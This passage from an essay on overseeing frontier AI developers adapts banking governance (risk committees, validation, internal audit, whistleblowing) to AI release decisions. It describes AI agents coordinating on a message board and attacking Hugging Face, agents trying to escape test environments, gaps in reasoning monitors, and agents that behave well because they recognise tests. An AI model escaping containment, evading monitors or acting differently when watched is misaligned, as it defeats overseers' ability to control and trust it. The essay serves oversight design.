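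This channel bypasses most of the people who could shorten or soften a warning. A researcher who thought the invented developer was counting the wrong thing could write to the company anonymously, and the directors would learn of it even if the safety group and the chief executive disagreed. SB 53 is meant to help people who want to keep their jobs, whereas the three employees OpenAI dismissed wrote to the SSC only after their dismissal.

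One of the channel's limits is speed. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board around 26 May, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Even if a team member had used the channel at once, the directors might not have learned of it until their next quarterly report. A report at the end of June would have given them 11 days to act. If their last report had come in mid-May, the next might not have come until August, a month after the attack began. A risk committee could fix this by asking to see serious reports within a day or two.

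The channel also covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who repairs a service that agents have crashed might not qualify. Someone who has seen strange notes between agents may not believe that they point to a catastrophe. To the people who had to deal with them, the early signs at OpenAI seemed more like a nuisance than a danger.

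Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 doesn't require them to send it to the board. But a director could ask for it, and executives would find it awkward to withhold from the board's risk committee a summary they already send to a state agency.

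### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The Accord's signatories are supposed to have auditors at least a year earlier, so their directors may already know what kind of findings to expect when the first Illinois audits are due.

Managers can't put off a fixed yearly audit until after a difficult launch, as they could if they chose when to commission it. A missed year would be obvious even to a new director. Auditors can also check each year whether the company dealt with the previous audit's findings.

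If an AI developer changed its safety policy as often as Anthropic did in 2026, an annual auditor would have to check whether it had followed each version while that version was in force, and might spend much of the audit on thresholds that no longer applied. A yearly audit is better suited to finding lasting weaknesses, such as tests that nobody monitors, than to judging whether next month's model is safe to release. To judge releases, the committee needs someone it can consult between audits.

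### The argument over self-policing

Trump said after the signing that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump worries that slowing down would let China take the lead in AI, and the Accord does not oblige anyone to slow down.

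Supporters also argue that the companies know far more about their models than any regulator, and that a detailed rule about testing could be out of date before it took effect. A rule written in 2024 might have required developers to test one agent at a time, and nobody would have looked for 1,200 of them cooperating on a message board. A promise to have working controls and let an outsider check them should stay relevant much longer. Zuckerberg, who could be expected to support the Accord because he signed it, called it a "significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers it in many ways a positive step, but warns that questions remain unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian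 think tank that generally opposes regulation.

Critics reply that a company can break a voluntary promise when keeping it would be expensive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The National Law Review is more sympathetic to the Accord but also points out the lack of legal consequences. It adds that if companies don't publish their audits, the public may have to take their word for the results.

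Secrecy also weakens one of the best arguments for a joint agreement. A developer that hires a strict auditor may lose sales to a rival that doesn't, so it helps if all six companies promise to hire strict auditors at the same time. But because they can't see each other's audits, if Google suspects that Meta has hired a lenient auditor, it has a reason to hire one too, and vice versa.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The signatories accepted that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The National Law Review suggests that a law could require controls, audits and a board committee, and set minimum standards for auditors' independence, while leaving most of the technical details to the companies and their auditors. Such a law would keep the flexibility that supporters want and address the critics' main complaint.

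Such a law would still need to be more demanding than the Accord. American banks that set up risk committees only because the law required it did not become measurably safer. An AI developer could likewise do only the minimum to comply with the Accord's four layers, with a friendly auditor and a committee that meets once a year. Lawmakers who want more than that would have to specify at least who hires the auditor, whether the auditor can speak to the directors alone, and whether the directors can delay a model's release until they have read the auditor's report.

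## How well do the banking arrangements fit an AI developer?

The banking arrangements for who reports to whom would fit an AI developer well. Within a few weeks, it could appoint an independent chair and give a risk officer direct access to the board. The arrangements for checking whether a measurement is right fit less well, because AI developers have few past losses to compare with their predictions, and most of the people who understand the tests work for the companies that build the models.

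### What banks can check and AI developers can't

A bank can check a risk estimate by comparing it with what later happens. Suppose its risk department predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default within a year. If the model is right, about 20 will default, and bad luck alone would rarely push the number above 30. If 60 default, even a director with no training in statistics can see that the model was wrong.

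Now suppose an AI developer estimates that its models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is

0.999¹⁰ = 99%.

If the true risk were 1 in 20 each year, the chance would still be

0.95¹⁰ = 60%.

So the developer could underestimate the danger fifty times over and probably still see a quiet decade.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they make better evidence. A developer could record how often its agents get out of their test environments and compare the number with what its staff predicted. But the count also depends on how closely the company monitors the agents, so if it doubles after the monitoring improves, the directors can't tell whether the agents are getting out more often.

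AI developers also have no common unit like a bank's capital. The framework of Campos and colleagues offers a partial substitute, since a developer that states its risk tolerance as a probability can hold each new model to the same figure. Suppose it will accept a 10% chance per year that someone uses its models to damage critical infrastructure, and that the chance is now 4%. One group of experts thinks a new model would add 4 percentage points without safeguards, and another thinks it would add 14. If the safeguards remove half of the increase, the two estimates are

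4% + (4% ÷ 2) = 6%

4% + (14% ÷ 2) = 11%.

One estimate puts the model within the tolerance and the other puts it over. The framework is still useful, because it makes the experts disagree about a number that directors can understand. But a developer that showed its board only the average, 8.5%, would hide the most important fact, which is that the estimates disagree about whether the model is within the tolerance.

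Banks also have supervisors who can demand answers. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies have been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements, but examiners may look at whether a bank can reconstruct an AI system's significant actions and reverse harmful ones, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

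A bank that uses an AI agent may have to explain to a federal examiner how it would stop the agent, but the company that built the agent has no American supervisor with comparable powers. Supervisors warned Silicon Valley Bank about its board, although the bank still failed. Without a supervisor of that kind, an AI developer's risk committee has to find out more for itself.

The committee could borrow an idea from the OCC's examiners and ask what a model has permission to do, as well as how capable it is. In an OCC example, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarizes in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a simple agent that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

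### Independent chairs and risk officers

The role of independent chair needs little adaptation, because the chair controls the agenda, papers and executive sessions in the same way at an AI developer as at a bank.

Finding the chair is harder. A bank can recruit a retired risk manager from another bank, but few people both understand AI evaluations and have no job or investment at an AI developer. The Federal Reserve's required three-year gap between working for a bank and chairing its risk committee would also be a bigger problem for an AI developer. Office loans haven't changed much in three years, but someone who left OpenAI at the end of 2023 left long before the company had agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. A developer could reasonably choose a chair with good judgement and less technical knowledge, provided that the chair had expert help.

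A chief risk officer (CRO) with direct access to the board also suits an AI developer, and evidence from the financial crisis somewhat supports having one. Schuett proposes that the CRO report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, as at a large American bank. The difficulty is deciding who should work for the CRO.

In Schuett's version of the three lines model, the people who run research projects and products form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. One senior executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, should have final responsibility for those risks, because sharing that responsibility can dilute it. The second line consists of the CRO's risk staff and the legal and compliance teams.

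Safety researchers know most about the dangers, but Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid putting them in the second line, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A researcher who has spent a year inventing a safeguard is also a poor judge of whether it works. But a CRO's department without any safety researchers would struggle to challenge anyone.

A sensible compromise would be to permanently move some of the people who run evaluations into the CRO's department. They would stop building models and safeguards, and their bonuses would not depend on launch dates. Banks do something similar with the specialists who check their statistical models.

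### Effective challenge and independent validation

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, was the main American text on checking banks' models for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency built it around "effective challenge", which depends on the critic's incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, later adopted the text with technical changes.

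The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) says that a model's critics have better incentives if they are separate from its developers and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. It says their influence comes from formal authority, their standing in the bank and support from senior people.

Few people at an AI developer would have the competence, incentives and influence that effective challenge requires. An evaluation researcher has the competence, but may own shares in the company and want to please a manager who is waiting to launch. An independent director has influence and fairly good incentives, but may not understand the test. An outside professor may be competent and independent, but nobody has to act on the professor's advice. The committee will probably have to combine several people to get effective challenge, for example by pairing an outsider who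 can find the fault with directors who can delay the release until someone fixes it.

The FDIC also warns that model users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. The researchers in the earlier example showed a similar bias when they rechecked only the tasks their model had solved, which meant they challenged only the result that hurt them.

Validation puts effective challenge into practice. Under the 2011 guidance, the staff who validated a model generally had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. They also monitored whether it still worked as conditions changed.

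An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's statistical model is the evaluation, because staff use it to turn test runs into an estimate of danger. A validator would first review the evaluation's design, and might object to a test that counts only successful escapes. The validator would then rescore the run logs without seeing the original scores and, after release, compare the results with customers' experience. If an agent exceeded its permissions in 1% of tasks during testing but in 4% of monitored tasks after release, the evaluation would need work.

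This comparison is possible for common kinds of misbehaviour but not for catastrophes. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that lacked data should pay more attention to a model's limits, inform senior managers fully and perhaps restrict the model's use. This was a fallback for banks, but an AI developer would lack data on every serious danger it tests for.

Developers already do some of this. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) mentions evaluations by separate teams, using questions that the model's developers cannot see. It also describes a team at Anthropic whose job is to show how the company's own methods for controlling its models could fail. Both kinds of challenge are useful, although the people doing them still work for the company's managers.

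### Why the older guidance suits AI developers better

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it were law. The agencies can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

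The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now tell banks that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk department. In 2011 they said directors should ensure that model risk stayed within their tolerance, but the governance section of the new guidance doesn't mention directors.

This looser approach is defensible at banks, where rigid separation can produce validators who satisfy the rule but understand very little. A bank also learns fairly soon whether its validators did good work. An AI developer may never learn this, or may learn it from a disaster, so it has to rely more on the validator having no reason to want a particular answer. The 2011 version is therefore the better one for an AI developer to copy.

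The 2011 guidance let the people who built a model do some of the validation, provided that an independent person reviewed their work critically and did additional checks. An AI developer with few outside experts could start by copying this arrangement.

### What internal auditors could do

Schuett distinguishes a CRO, who tells the board how large the risk is, from a head of internal audit, who tells it how far it can trust the CRO's report. The auditor might say, for example, that the method behind the risk figure is flawed.

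In Schuett's account, the auditors at an AI developer would examine how the company chooses which dangers to test for, and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge biased readings. They could use early results to predict later ones, which would help show how far test results apply elsewhere. They would interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following its safety framework or complying only superficially. They could also hire outsiders to try to breach the company's computer security, and receive complaints from employees afraid to go to their managers.

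Internal auditors usually follow an established method, but AI developers don't yet have one to give them. Schuett thinks any method could quickly go out of date as the technology changes. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he also suggests hiring auditors and AI specialists and training each group in the other's subject.

But a lot of useful auditing doesn't require much knowledge of AI. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitors for reading models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. An auditor with lists of every evaluation and every monitor might have noticed the gap in an afternoon, without needing an opinion about why agents misbehave.

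The evidence that internal audit reduces risk is thin. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and managers may simply feel safer after an audit. Schuett accepts that his case for AI companies is largely theoretical.

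When Schuett argued for internal audit, no leading AI developer seemed to have such a function. The White House Accord now includes a commitment to have an internal team check controls, but no commitment that the team will be independent of the managers who run them. A team without that independence would be closer to a second line of defence than to internal audit.

### Who can go around the chief executive?

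A risk committee could get independent information from at least five groups. The ratings here are rough judgements that would depend on the details of each job or contract.

| Who reports | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Daily, if researchers cooperate | Broad, with help from specialists on the tests | Moderate, if the committee controls pay and dismissal | Hours |
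| Internal auditors | Any records and meetings the board authorises | Good on procedures, usually weaker on AI | Fairly high, but managers can influence them informally | Weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly raw logs and unreleased models | High | High at first, but may decline | Hours or days |
| Outside testers | Whatever the company provides for each test | High | High, unless the company controls what they can report | Days or weeks |
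| The committee's own technical staff | Whatever the directors can demand | High, if the committee can recruit them | High, because they work for the directors | Hours or days |

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators among their staff, where they could see a strange result on the day it appears. Their value to the board depends on who can end their contract and whether they may write to the committee without asking permission. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had unusual access to OpenAI, but the company still set the scope of their investigation.

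Outside testers have less to lose by displeasing the company, but they often arrive late and see less. Schuett points out that they may lack context, that companies may not want to give them sensitive information, and that their assessments usually cover a single point in time. He sees them as an addition to internal auditors rather than a replacement.

The committee's own staff would fill a different gap. An embedded evaluator can find a problem, and a CRO can object to a release, but a part-time director still needs someone to read their reports and notice where they conflict. Suppose the committee hired four specialists at $1 million a year each. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the cost would be

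$4 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.02%.

If a committee could have only one of the five, this would probably be the best choice, as long as the directors had a right to see the raw results, because specialists who could read only board papers would add very little.

Having all five could leave directors with too many uncoordinated reports, which leads to what auditors call "assurance fatigue". Each group may also assume that another has checked the difficult part. The committee could reduce both risks by keeping one list of the main dangers that records who last checked each one and when. California's whistleblower channel would remain a backup for warnings that none of the five passed on.

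### A release decision due in five days

The invented developer's agent never escaped in 20 test runs, but it looked for a way out in three of them. Two of the seven people in the developer's safety group wanted 300 more runs, which would take a fortnight. It is Monday, and the company wants to release the agent on Friday, though its risk committee has the power to stop the release.

The chief executive's staff send a two-page recommendation to release the agent with extra monitoring. The committee's rules require them to attach the number of runs, the definition of a failure, the results at several levels of effort and a list of anything they excluded after seeing the scores. Anyone in the safety group who disagreed must also be allowed to write a page that nobody else may edit. The three long searches and the request for 300 runs appear on that page.

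On Tuesday the committee's technical adviser asks for the logs of those three runs and of five others the adviser picks at random. An embedded evaluator rescores all 20 runs without seeing the original scores, and the evaluation team starts running more tests.

By Wednesday the evaluator has found a fourth attempt to break out that the scoring program missed. The agent therefore tried in 4 of 20 runs, or 20%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The chief executive's paper reported no failures in the same 20 runs.

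The team can complete about 21 runs a day at the rate the dissenters assumed, so it has 64 more by Thursday night. The agent makes several more attempts to escape but never succeeds. The company now has 84 runs without an escape, and the highest escape rate it can't rule out has fallen from 14% to about 3.5%. The full 300 extra runs would bring that figure below 1%.

The chair holds an executive session on Thursday evening with the CRO, the two dissenters and one of the five people who favoured release. She asks each of them what result would change their mind. They mostly agree about the agent. The person who favoured release expects it to escape occasionally but thinks the monitoring would catch it within half an hour. The dissenters point out that nobody has tested the monitoring on an agent this capable. The experts were therefore arguing about the monitoring, while the directors had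 thought they were deciding whether 84 runs were enough.

The committee also has to weigh the cost of waiting. Say that a fortnight's delay would cost the company $150 million, and that an escape after release would cause $2 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $200 million. Counting everyone's losses, the delay is worthwhile if it has more than a

$150 million ÷ $2 billion = 7.5%

chance of preventing the damage. Counting only the company's losses, the chance would have to be above

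$150 million ÷ $200 million = 75%.

Directors who thought only of shareholders would almost certainly release the agent.

On Friday the committee allows a release to 50 customers, with the agent cut off from the open internet. The company can release the agent more widely once it has finished the 300 runs and staged some escapes to test the monitor. The directors write down in advance which results would stop the wider release.

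The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance contains a similar compromise. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is finished, if it tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. At an AI developer, urgency could easily become normal, so a limited release needs to end on a set date unless the tests are complete by then. The compromise also works only if the company keeps control of the model. As Schuett notes, a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

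The committee might still have made the wrong decision. Something could go badly wrong even with only fifty customers, and if the agent is harmless, the company has lost two weeks of sales for nothing.

### Delay, leaks, capture and inexpert directors

Managers will object that all this checking takes time, and Schuett agrees. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He replies that rushing can also be expensive, citing the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. The example is weak because Bard's mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous. A better reply is that much of the delay comes from starting late. If an embedded evaluator had told the committee about the long searches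 when they happened, the 300 runs could have been finished before anyone set a launch date.

Leaks are a more serious worry. Run logs can contain working methods for breaking into computers, and every extra reader might lose them or pass them on. The committee can limit this risk by having its advisers read the logs on the company's machines. It can also leave the details of an attack out of its papers, since directors don't need the code to understand that an agent looked for a way to escape.

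Confidentiality can also become an excuse. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed safety employees is partly about what they were allowed to share. Whoever is right, a written rule letting staff and evaluators show the committee anything relevant to safety would help both sides. Staff would know what they could send, and the company could still punish anyone who gave the same material to a journalist.

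Someone hired to watch managers may also end up on their side. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and an evaluator who works closely with researchers for two years will probably come to see things their way. The committee can control evaluators' contracts and replace the evaluators every couple of years, although each new one will take months to learn how the company works. Using several sources also helps, but less so if the auditor, the evaluator and the CRO all rely on the same logs, because gaps in those logs could lead all three to the same wrong conclusion.

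The last objection is that directors can't judge technical evidence, however many people explain it. They may side with the most confident speaker, or demand more tests because that feels safe. This is partly true, and is a good reason to have at least one director who can read an evaluation. But directors mostly need to know where the experts disagree and what would settle the matter. A director who can't tell whether 84 runs are enough can still require both sides to write down, before the next run starts, what result would prove them wrong. This won't help if all the experts share the same mistake, for example because the agent recognised the tests and behaved well in every one. The directors will then share it too.
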